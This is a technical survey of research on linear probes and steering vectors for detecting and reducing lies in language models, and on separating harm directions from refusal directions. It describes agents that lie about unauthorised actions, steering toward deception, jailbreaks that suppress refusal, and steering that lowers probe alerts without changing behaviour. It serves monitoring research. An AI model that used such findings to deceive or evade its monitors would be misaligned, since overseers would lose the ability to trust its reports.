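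The honesty direction did not work in every setting. The original tests used reports that followed a late request for permission, and in these the agent typically lied by saying it had not acted because someone refused. When the researchers let other episodes continue after a violation, such requests were rare and the lies took different forms. Honesty steering did not help there, as the share of false reports rose from 0.48 to 0.60. A new direction built from these episodes still left the share at 0.53. The first direction may therefore have countered one kind of false report instead of making the model more honest in general. Preventing the unauthorised action was a more reliable way to prevent the lie than honesty steering.

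### Pushes that work only towards deception

Al Zami and colleagues derived directions from role-play in Llama-3.3-70B. The model answered questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They used the mean difference between the two groups as a direction, which required no labelled lies. One version used 15 roles from earlier work, and an extended version used 25, including some that deny knowing things they know. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest.

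The steering test used 27 scenarios in which the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. An AI grader scored each answer 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, without knowing which direction had been used to steer the model. The AUROC in the table is an average over five sets of lies.

| Direction | AUROC | Disclosure, honest push | Disclosure, deceptive push |
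|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Trained probe | 0.778 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Role-play, 15 roles | 0.798 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Role-play, 25 roles | 0.899 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Two random directions | – | 0.43 and 0.46 | 0.48 and 0.52 |

The probe and the role-play direction from the smaller set of roles detected lies about equally well, but steering toward deception reduced disclosure by 0.28 with the role-play direction and by only 0.09 with the probe. Adding roles improved detection by 0.10 but did not change the effect of steering toward deception. Better detection did not bring stronger steering here, although the best monitor in the table was also one of the two strongest steering directions. With only 27 scenarios, the confidence intervals for the probe and the role-play directions overlap.

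None of the directions clearly made the model more honest. The largest increase, from 0.48 to 0.61, has a 95% interval that starts at zero. Steering towards deception may have changed the model's style more than its honesty, since the steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters. In an earlier run on other questions, with a push that did not scale with the activation, the role-play directions had no more effect than random ones.

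A direction for knowledge shows how a lie detector can steer a model the wrong way. Al Zami and colleagues asked Llama questions that it could answer and questions that nobody could answer, and followed each with the same reply, that it did not know. The direction points from the unanswerable questions to the answerable ones. A high score suggests that the model knows the answer, so if it says that it doesn't, it is probably lying. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials with an AUROC of 0.793, while the central 95% of random directions reached at most 0.733.

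Treating this as a deception direction and subtracting it can make the model less honest. In a small test, subtracting it made the model falsely deny knowing answers that it still gave in a separate check. The share of denials on these questions rose from 5% to 70%. The score indicates a lie only when the model has already denied knowing the answer. Subtracting the direction probably weakened the signal that the model knew the answer, but did not remove the tendency to deny knowing it.

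Adding the direction had no useful effect. In a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to hide the user's gender, a similar direction led to more disclosures than one random direction did, but both adding and subtracting it had this effect. These tests were small, and the AI model that read the answers had information about how they were steered.

### One set of training pairs for both tasks

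Casademunt and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the formula. They studied two Qwen3 models that often give false answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention.

Both directions came from 306 pairs much like Bajwa and Poesio's. In each pair, the assistant states the same fact, once after a request for accurate information and once after a request for false information. Casademunt and colleagues fitted the probe with logistic regression but steered with the mean difference, because earlier work had found that the mean difference works better for steering.

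The models answered each question ten times, and a fact counted as revealed if more answers stated it correctly than contradicted it. With steering, the share of revealed facts rose from 69% to 85% in Qwen3-32B and from 27% to 40% in the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. The share of facts that the answers mostly contradicted fell from 22% to 10% in the larger model and from 44% to 37% in the smaller one. Adding random noise to the activations had little effect, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

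The probe had a balanced accuracy of 71% in the larger model, Qwen3-32B, and 83% in the smaller one. In Qwen3-32B it flagged 86% of the false answers, but also 43% of the true ones. Asking Qwen3-32B to assess its own answer as if another model had written it gave a balanced accuracy of 86%. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, revealed 98% of the facts. Steering closed more than half of the gap to that level in Qwen3-32B, but less than a fifth in the smaller model, even though the probe was more accurate there. Two models are too few to show a pattern, but these results give no sign that accurate detection predicts successful steering.

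A vector from a single pair of answers, one admitting to deceptive aims and one denying them, improved the honesty score about as much as the vector from 306 pairs. But it did not reduce the number of lies on the ten questions used for tuning, whereas the vector from 306 pairs did.

It's also unclear whether the vector made the models more honest or just less able to withhold information. The models revealed 86% and 43% of the facts when their refusal direction was removed, slightly more than with honesty steering. Putting unrelated conversations before the question also improved the answers.

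Casademunt and colleagues could have tested the effect of the formula alone by steering with the probe's direction and detecting lies with the mean difference, while keeping the pairs, layer and token the same. The company could run this test on its own reports, comparing the directions at equal side effects. The test should include different kinds of lies, because the honesty direction for Muse failed when the false reports took another form.

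## Do harm detection and refusal steering need different directions?

Language models usually refuse harmful requests, so the same training examples can produce a direction for the harmfulness of the request or for the model's refusal. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models represent the two separately, and that which one researchers find depends largely on the token at which they read the activations. The separation has limits, because adding a harm direction can also make a model refuse.

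Suppose the company's model gets two requests. One asks for a program that secretly records colleagues' passwords, and the model writes it. The other asks how to kill a frozen process, a routine task for a programmer, and the model refuses because of the word "kill". A harm monitor should flag only the password request, but a monitor that detects refusal instead of harm would flag only the question about the frozen process.

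### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at every layer and at every token of the fixed template text between the instruction and the reply. From these candidate directions, they chose the one that controlled refusal best when they added or ablated it, as long as it changed little else.

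Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. A single mean difference could therefore induce refusal and was also necessary for it.

In this experiment, Arditi and colleagues used requests labeled harmful or harmless, but they chose the direction for how well it controlled refusal, not for how well it classified requests. People later used it as a harm detector. The original data can't show whether that is justified, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones.

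### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations in typical cases with those for harmful requests it had accepted and harmless requests it had refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template.

| Request | Closest typical group, last token of the request | Closest typical group, last token of the prompt |
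|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

At the last token of the request, the activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later they tended to group by whether the model was about to refuse. The activations for the password program request would therefore resemble those for other harmful requests at the earlier token and those for other accepted requests at the later one.

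Zhao and colleagues took the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, as a harm direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only around 0.1. The refusal direction is also a mean difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the formula can't explain why the two directions differ.

The harm direction can still steer. Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the two directions work differently, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical answers.

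| Request | Without steering | With the harm direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The results for the harm direction are good evidence that it affects how the model assesses a request. A direction that only promoted refusal words would not make the model say "Certainly", which is the opposite of a refusal.

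The refusal direction is harder to interpret because "No" is both the right answer for the cake and a word of refusal. Steering along this direction also made the model answer "No" when asked whether a request for a bomb could cause harm, so it probably promotes "No" regardless of the question. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues described the effect as shallow, directly producing refusal tokens. They added that the model might decline to answer altogether if it weren't told to choose between two words. The test shows that the refusal direction promotes refusal, but it can't rule out some effect on the model's assessment of harm.

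The difference matters most for a monitor when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harm signal stayed high for some of them. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left its harm signal mostly intact. A monitor based on the refusal direction would tend to miss these cases.

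Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by finding the group closest to the request's activation, measured at the end of the request. It recognised 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text.

In a later comparison, Llama Guard 3 outperformed Latent Guard instead. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured an AUROC of 0.959 for Latent Guard and 0.994 for Llama Guard 3. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless requests, Latent Guard caught 58% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. These requests were plainly worded, so Latent Guard's advantage may be limited to disguised ones.

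### How much depends on where one reads

Llorente-Saguer also tested whether harm detection needs the refusal direction, using 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Other people had already removed the refusal direction from four of them. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests detected harm in these four about as well as in their original versions, with AUROCs within 0.003. It also worked in models without any chat training. The harm signal therefore seems to exist before a model learns to refuse and to remain after the refusal direction is removed.

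The same experiments are a reason to interpret small cosines carefully. Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from the largest value that each activation entry reached anywhere in the prompt, and another from the last token of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues had done. Both used the same labels, but the directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.3). Each still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of about 0.91 or more on activations extracted by the other method. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the directions reflect two features or two views of one feature.

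This weakens the argument based on the cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2, because a change of token could rotate the direction even if the model had only one concept. But the change of token doesn't explain the exceptions that changed groups between the two tokens, or why the harm direction produced "Certainly".

The overlap between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B. It was highest around layer 12 of 32 and fell to nearly zero in late layers. They found similar geometry in five families of models. The company might therefore be able to use one direction for both tasks in the middle of the model, but not near the end.

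Chua and colleagues built a defence by training models so that harmful requests scored high along both directions and harmless requests along neither. Averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 4.67 times less often in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 times less often in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models did not refuse more harmless requests than before. This is what one would expect if jailbreaks succeed because the link between recognising harm and refusing is weak. But the training also used written refusals as targets, which may account for part of the improvement.

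Both the harm direction and the refusal direction can pick up features of the data unrelated to harm. Every request in AdvBench, a common source of harmful requests, ends with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common source of harmless ones, almost never do. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation mark alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed it before fitting any directions. This could be a severe problem for a direction read at the end of the request, because the last token may be the full stop itself. Arditi and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca and some of their harmful ones from AdvBench, but they chose their direction by its effect on refusal, which gave them some protection.

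Individual words can mislead a monitor in the same way. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing, when the most predictive words were missing. Such a probe could flag the question about killing a frozen process and miss a politely worded request for the password program.

### Many refusal directions with similar effects

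Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate mean-difference direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person, using activations from just before the reply. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

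Despite these differences, steering with the directions had similar effects. The test used 200 requests, half of them harmful and half benign, and the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. In Gemma, each of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% for harmful requests and at least 93% for benign ones. The share of correct decisions stayed between 49% and 51.5%, so steering did not make the model any better at choosing what to refuse.

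The similarity is partly due to strong steering, since two directions that both produce refusals almost every time can't differ much in refusal rate. The similarity was also weaker in the other models. The direction from incomplete questions raised refusals of harmful requests to only 65% in Llama-3-8B and left them at 50% in Qwen-7B.

Ablation showed that the categories don't all rely on the same direction. Without the safety direction, the models refused few of the requests they had previously refused for safety reasons, but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or personal ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders found a small core of features common to all categories and many others that occurred in only one or a few. The common core would explain why different directions have similar effects on the number of refusals.

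The other features seem to affect what a refusal looks like. Steering along the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while steering along directions from safety data produced warnings about harm or illegality.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect on wording. They asked Gemma-2-9B questions about itself that it already declined to answer, such as what its system prompt was. Then they added the mean difference between harmful and ordinary requests. At the highest strength, words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but its stated reason changed from being a language model to the risk of harm.

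The reverse effect was much weaker. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, phrases such as "as an AI" rose only from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. They derived each direction from 10 examples per class and tested it on 10 requests, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but all 10 answers shifted towards the language of harm.

Counting refusals would not have revealed this change. If the company wants its model to explain honestly why it won't do something, it has to read the steered refusals as well as count them. It also has to choose the layer carefully, because Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that late layers can determine whether a refusal signal reaches the text.

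### Detection, steering and ablation compared

The comparisons of harm and refusal mostly used mean differences. An independent test from April 2026 compared directions found by mean difference with directions found by logistic regression, for both refusal and sycophancy. It used each direction to detect the behaviour, to steer against it, and to check by ablation whether the model relied on the direction.

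Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour in new examples with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and steering with a larger push had a larger effect. Ablation gave mixed results:

| Model and behaviour | Did ablating the mean difference reduce the behaviour? | Did ablating the logistic direction reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, it rose by 3 percentage points | Yes |
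| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No (AUROC only 0.49) | Not at three of four checkpoints |

The sycophancy results are expected given Fel and colleagues' finding that ablating a classifier's direction can leave the signal available elsewhere. For refusal in Gemma, the logistic direction passed the test and the mean difference failed, so the mean difference is not always closer to what the model uses.

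The proposed explanation is that the mean difference sometimes consists largely of a confound, such as formal language or sentence length. The experiment tested this by removing the main direction of variation within the classes, rescaling the remaining variation (whitening), and computing the mean difference again. If the new direction is close to the old one, a confound of this kind can't have contributed much. In Llama-3, the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 1.00 for sycophancy and at least 0.92 for refusal. For refusal in other models, it was 0.54 in Gemma-2 and 0.12 in Mistral. Ablating the corrected direction in Gemma lowered refusals by 17 percentage points.

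A direction can steer a model and still fail the ablation test. Suppose activations have two entries, where refusal depends only on the first and the second measures formal language. If the harmful requests in the training data were also more formal, the mean difference might be (1, 3). A push of length one along this direction raises the first entry by 0.32, so a strong enough push can steer the model. But if a harmful request in casual language has an activation of (1, 0), ablating the direction changes it to (0.9, −0.3), which leaves 90% of the refusal signal.

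A harmful request that is as formal as the training data has an activation of (1, 3), and ablation reduces it to (0, 0). A confound therefore explains the failure only if it was weaker or absent in the test requests. Comparing formal and casual requests could have tested this.

These results don't show which direction is better for steering. All the directions steered the model, but the test did not compare how strongly they did so at equal side effects, a comparison Sadeghi and Becker made for truthfulness. The ablation test could also miss a model's reliance on a direction, because later layers may restore the signal that ablation removed.

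The proposed rule is to use the corrected direction when the cosine is below 0.80. This rule gave the correct choice in all 22 cases, including 5 in which neither direction passed. But the threshold came from the same 22 cases, which covered only two behaviours, and any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have worked equally well on them.

It is also unclear how far such results apply beyond the models tested. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models that other researchers had pretrained on the same data from different random starting points, then measured how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak. These rates correlated at 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs, and at 0.98 between two copies of the same run that differed only in the order of the later training examples.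 They did not compare steering directions, but if the weak points of refusal vary this much by chance, the directions that control refusal might too. The company should therefore repeat its tests whenever it replaces the underlying model, even if the new one was trained the same way.

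## Can one direction do both jobs?

One direction can sometimes be used for both monitoring and steering with little loss. For truthfulness in Llama, a compromise between the best probe and the mean difference detected truthfulness almost as well as the probe and had about three quarters of the mean difference's steering effect. Other researchers have trained one direction for both jobs, or made models more honest by steering along a probe's direction. Few of them compared the shared direction with a good separate direction for each job. Sharing a direction also saves little testing.

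### The theory that links reading to steering

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that reading directions and steering directions correspond. Their theory covers the last step of a language model, where the logit of a token y is the dot product of the final activation λ and the token's vector of output weights γ(y). They treat a concept as a choice between two words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen".

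The logits of "queen" and "king" differ by λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the difference between the weight vectors points the same way for every such pair, its direction γ̄ works as a probe for the concept. A steering direction λ̄, when added to λ, must change the odds between "king" and "queen" without changing concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the word is English or French.

Suppose the reading direction is (1, 0) for honesty and (0.6, 0.8) for technical language. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the honesty score by 1, but also the technical score by 0.6. To keep the technical score unchanged, the added vector must be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), so the steering direction for honesty is (0.8, −0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the reading direction for honesty.

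The causal inner product gives a general formula for this step. It replaces the dot product a·b with aᵀMb, where the matrix M makes the inner product zero for the reading directions of any two concepts that can vary independently. For honesty (H) and any such concept Z, this means

γ̄_Zᵀ(Mγ̄_H) = 0

The vector Mγ̄_H is therefore perpendicular, in the ordinary sense, to the reading directions of all the other concepts. If those directions span all the remaining dimensions, only one line is perpendicular to them all, so the steering direction λ̄_H must lie along Mγ̄_H. In the example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying M by (1, 0) gives (1, −0.75), which points along (0.8, −0.6). Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse covariance of the model's output weights over the vocabulary.

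A change of coordinates makes the reading and steering directions equal, but an engineer adds vectors in the model's own coordinates, where the reading direction is still γ̄_H and the steering direction is still Mγ̄_H. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the output weights by a matrix A and the activations by the inverse of its transpose. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, so the model's predictions stay the same. If AᵀA = M, both directions become Aγ̄_H in the new coordinates.

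The discriminant and the mean difference are similarly related, because multiplying the discriminant by Σ_W gives the mean difference. In both cases a matrix turns the reading direction into the steering direction. The theory therefore supports computing both directions from one estimate of the concept, which is different from using one vector for both jobs.

Park and colleagues' account also has limits as a guide to honesty, because honesty is not a choice between two words. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that the definition of the causal inner product is too permissive. Their transformation makes almost all directions nearly perpendicular, so finding that two concepts are perpendicular under it is weak evidence that M is the right matrix. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the idea of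 concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Whether reading and steering share a direction depends on which of these hypotheses is used.

Even without the correction, a push along a reading direction at the last step always raises that direction's score, because γ̄·γ̄ is positive, but it also changes other things. One direction did both jobs when Galeone and colleagues removed code-block markers from JSON, a behaviour that depends on a choice between two tokens. They steered with a reading direction, the difference between two tokens' output weights. Below a strength of 2.5 the model wrapped every answer in markers, and above 3.5 it wrapped none. All the answers were still valid and correct, probably because the push was only 0.6% as long as the activation.

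### Training one direction for both jobs

Wu and colleagues called their jointly trained direction ReFT-r1, for rank-1 representation finetuning. The method trains a vector w of length one. At each token it computes a detection score, which is w·h or zero if w·h is negative. It then averages the k highest scores in the text and pushes every token by that amount:

h → h + (average of the k highest scores) × w

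Training adjusts w until the steered model gives a high probability to responses that contain the concept. A penalty keeps the scores outside the top k small. The objective has no separate term for classification errors, but it encourages detection indirectly, because a direction that scores low on text about the concept produces almost no steering.

The next table compares ReFT-r1 with the probe for detection and with the mean difference for steering. Steering scores range from 0 to 2.

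| Model and layer | AUROC, ReFT-r1 | AUROC, probe | Steering, ReFT-r1 | Steering, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.633 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.965 | 0.946 | 0.509 | 0.178 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.966 | 0.933 | 0.630 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.869 | 0.942 | 0.401 | 0.158 |

On average, ReFT-r1 had an AUROC of 0.938, about the same as the probe and the mean difference. It also steered about two to three times as well as the mean difference, depending on the layer. At layer 31 of the larger model, however, it was clearly worse at detection, so using one direction for both jobs hurt detection there, which the average doesn't show.

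The result does not show that combining the two jobs improves steering. ReFT-r1 was trained on the model's outputs, while the mean difference involves no training, and this alone could explain the gap. A fairer comparison would be with a vector trained on the same kind of outputs but only for steering. Wu and colleagues included one, but it scored 0.026, the lowest of all their methods. A score that low suggests the training or the scaling went wrong, so ReFT-r1 was never compared with a strong vector trained only for steering. The detection test was also easy, because vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the concepts.

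Shafran and Geva restricted an ordinary linear probe to directions that the later layers respond to. For each concept and layer, they averaged the sensitivity matrix G over the training texts, counting effects on the next token and on the seven after it. They kept the 128 directions with the largest average effect, out of several thousand. Then they trained the probe, projecting it back into the subspace spanned by these directions after every training step. They call the result a causal probe.

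Causal probes steered better than ordinary ones in all four models. The median improvement was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, on a score that combined fluency with how well the text expressed the concept. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, so the error rate rose by more than half, from 6.2% to 9.6%.

The causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, so an engineer who only needs to steer would gain little from the extra computation. A causal probe is useful if one vector has to be used for both monitoring and steering, and the mean difference detects poorly. The restriction is also based only on capacity, one of the three factors in Shafran and Geva's formula. It removes directions that have almost no effect, but it can't ensure that the remaining ones promote the right concept.

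### Compromises between two directions

A simpler approach is to mix a detection direction with a steering direction. Galeone and colleagues rotated their hand-picked detector towards the refusal direction:

d(θ) = cos θ × d_detect + sin θ × d_refuse

where d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector. They tried six angles on 20 invented names, and the model refused between 16 and 18 of them at every angle. Differences this small can't identify the best angle, but they chose 15 degrees for a larger test.

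| Questions | Without steering | With the 15-degree direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| 30 with plausible invented facts | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| 55 about real things | none wrongly refused | 1 wrongly refused |

The rotated direction clearly steers the model, but the larger test compared it only with no steering. The unrotated detector might have done just as well, since it was one of the directions that worked on the 20 names.

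Galeone and colleagues say the rotated direction keeps 97% of the detector's sensitivity because the cosine of 15 degrees is 0.97, but a high cosine does not guarantee this. Suppose the class averages are 4 standard deviations apart along the detector, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If the activations' standard deviation is ten times as large along the refusal part, and this variation is unrelated to the classes, the rotated direction has an AUROC of only 0.84. The engineer therefore has to measure detection again after any rotation.

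Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of compromise directions on both monitoring and steering, and their results contain the best argument for using one direction for both. For truthfulness in Llama, moving from the best probe, at λ = τ, to λ = 10τ lowered the AUROC only from 0.960 to 0.954 but raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of the effect achieved with the mean difference.

If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.960 catches 56% of the lies when its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest reports. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.954 catches 52%, and one with 0.89, the highest that the mean difference reached in any of Sadeghi and Becker's main comparisons, catches 28%. The compromise is a far better monitor than the mean difference. It steers well enough if the company can accept either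 losing a quarter of the steering effect or pushing harder and getting a somewhat larger side effect.

At 10τ, the steering effect for truthfulness was 80% of the mean difference's in Qwen and 107% in Gemma. For sentiment it was above 120% in all three models, so the compromise steered better than the mean difference, which is the direction people normally use. Sadeghi and Becker checked this advantage by choosing the best λ on one set of reviews and testing it on another. The chosen directions beat the mean difference by 31% in Llama, 56% in Qwen and 27% in Gemma, with the same side effect.

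Computing the directions from the short prompts being steered, instead of from longer reviews, removed most of this advantage. The gain fell to 3% in Llama, and in Gemma the chosen direction did 1% worse than the mean difference. Only Qwen kept a clear gain, of 31%. The mean difference from long reviews probably contains features that matter little after the first 24 words, and the covariance correction may remove some of them. An engineer who can collect examples that match the steering situation may not need the correction for steering.

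Sometimes the probe's direction also works well enough for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker steered uncertain wrong answers towards "I don't know", the probe's direction produced almost as many admissions of ignorance as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, and about three quarters as many in Llama.

### Steering along an honesty probe

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) make the most practical case for using one direction for both jobs, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Their training scenarios resemble the daily report. The model plays an assistant that made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each prompt has two versions, one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect. They averaged the activations over each response,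 trained a logistic regression probe on 50 such pairs, and steered along the probe's weight vector.

Two of their three methods also use the probe's decision boundary, and steer only tokens that score below it. Suppose the boundary is a score of 5, honest responses average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and deceptive ones average 3. The table shows how each method would change the scores of three tokens at the strengths the researchers chose for Llama-3.3-70B.

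| Method | Rule | Score of 4 becomes | Score of 4.9 becomes | Score of 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Add 4 times the gap between the class averages | 20 | 20.9 | 22 |
| Target | If below the boundary, move to 36 standard deviations above the honest average | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| Mirror | If below the boundary, add 8 times the distance to the boundary | 12 | 5.7 | 6 |

The target method pushes far beyond the range of honest responses. However, 36 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation comes from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do. The mirror method barely changes tokens near the boundary, where the probe's output is least certain.

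Herbster and colleagues tested all three methods on 112 new scenarios in which the prompt told the model to deflect. A language model rated the honesty of each answer from 0 to 100. They then tested the same settings on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Method | Honesty, new scenarios | Honest answers on MASK | Correct answers on MMLU |
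|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The MASK results are the stronger evidence because the researchers chose the layer and strength on their own scenarios rather than on MASK. The target method gave the most honest answers but lost 16 points on MMLU. In Llama, ordinary text often scores near or below the honesty boundary, so the method also steers answers that have nothing to do with deception. As a monitor, the same probe would raise many false alarms on such text. The mirror method kept most of the gain in honesty and lost only about 3 points on MMLU.

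The probe in this apparent counterexample to the split between probes and steering vectors was unusually close to the mean difference. In Llama, the cosine between them averaged 0.94 over the layers, compared with 0.25 to 0.46 in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. At a cosine of 0.94, a push along the probe is mostly a push along the mean difference, so its success is little evidence of how well probes that differ more would steer.

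The penalty in logistic regression may partly explain the similarity. When the penalty keeps w close to zero, the predicted probability is about one half for every example. Training then adds the activations of honest examples to w and subtracts those of deceptive ones, all with equal weight. If there are equally many examples of both kinds, the result points along the mean difference. A stronger penalty therefore works somewhat like a larger λ. A company could train its probe with several penalties and test whether any gives a good compromise.

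Qwen3.6-27B is a harder test because the average cosine with the mean difference was 0.80. Steering raised the honesty score from 31 to between 54 and 80, depending on the method, so a direction that differs more clearly from the mean difference can also work for steering. Herbster and colleagues suggest that logistic regression may be the better choice when the classes overlap more, as they did in Qwen. But they compared only the cosines and did not steer with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness give a reason to doubt the suggestion.

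### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a mean difference for both monitoring and steering. They computed each vector as the difference in mean activations between responses that do and don't show a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The score along this vector at the last token of the prompt helped predict how strongly the response would show the trait, and adding or subtracting the vector strengthened or weakened the trait.

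The monitor worked mainly by distinguishing prompts that encouraged a trait from prompts that discouraged it, and was less informative about differences between prompts of the same type. This is a serious limitation for the company because nobody tells its model to lie about the tests. Luikham's probes at the last prompt token had the same difficulty with spontaneous lies, although vectors from that token steered well. A correlation between score and behaviour also doesn't show how much better a probe trained for detection would do.

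### When is a shared direction good enough?

Using one direction for both jobs saves little work. Once an engineer has stored the activations for training a probe, calculating a mean difference from them takes almost no extra computation or memory. Most of the work is testing. The company has to measure missed lies and false alarms for the monitor, and read steered reports for the steering vector. It needs both tests even if it uses a single vector, because a vector that does one job well may not do the other well.

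The main practical benefit of using one direction for both jobs is that the push and the score share a scale. If the direction has length one, a push of 3 raises the score by exactly 3 at that layer, so an engineer can use the score to calculate how far to push, as in the target and mirror methods. With a monitoring direction w and a separate steering direction v, a push of 3 changes the score by 3(w·v). The engineer can correct for this unless w and v are nearly perpendicular, because then even a large push barely changes the score.

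The company may also save work by reusing a shared direction when it updates its model. Herbster and colleagues further trained Llama on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK score to 46.2%. Applying the original model's honesty direction with the target method raised the score to 79.4%. If this holds for other updates, the company could keep its direction and repeat only the tests. Separate directions might still work just as well after such training, so this result supports reusing old directions more than sharing one.

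The company should therefore compare a shared direction with the best probe on detection and with the mean difference on steering, at equal side effects. Testing a few values of λ between the two is enough to show whether a compromise exists. The acceptable loss depends on how the company uses each tool. The convenience of one vector may not justify missing 48% of lies instead of 44% if the monitor is the only protection against a false report, but the same loss may hardly matter if engineers also check the test logs.

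## What happens when a monitor and a steering vector run in the same model?

A steering vector can change a monitor's score directly, whether or not it changes what the model writes. Suppose the company steers its model towards honesty and also watches for lies with a probe at the same layer. Alerts will become rarer as soon as the steering starts, even if the model keeps lying about its tests as often as before. To avoid this, the monitor has to read activations that the steering hasn't affected. The company can also use such a monitor to choose when to steer, which spares most ordinary text from side effects.

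### How a push shifts the score

When steering adds a·v to an activation h, the score of a probe with direction w becomes

w·(h + a·v) = w·h + a(w·v)

The shift a(w·v) depends only on the two directions and the strength. The later layers, which determine the text, don't appear in it.

Now let v be the mean difference scaled to length one, Δμ/‖Δμ‖. The average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, so the shift is

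a(w·Δμ)/‖Δμ‖ = (a/‖Δμ‖) × (gap between the average scores)

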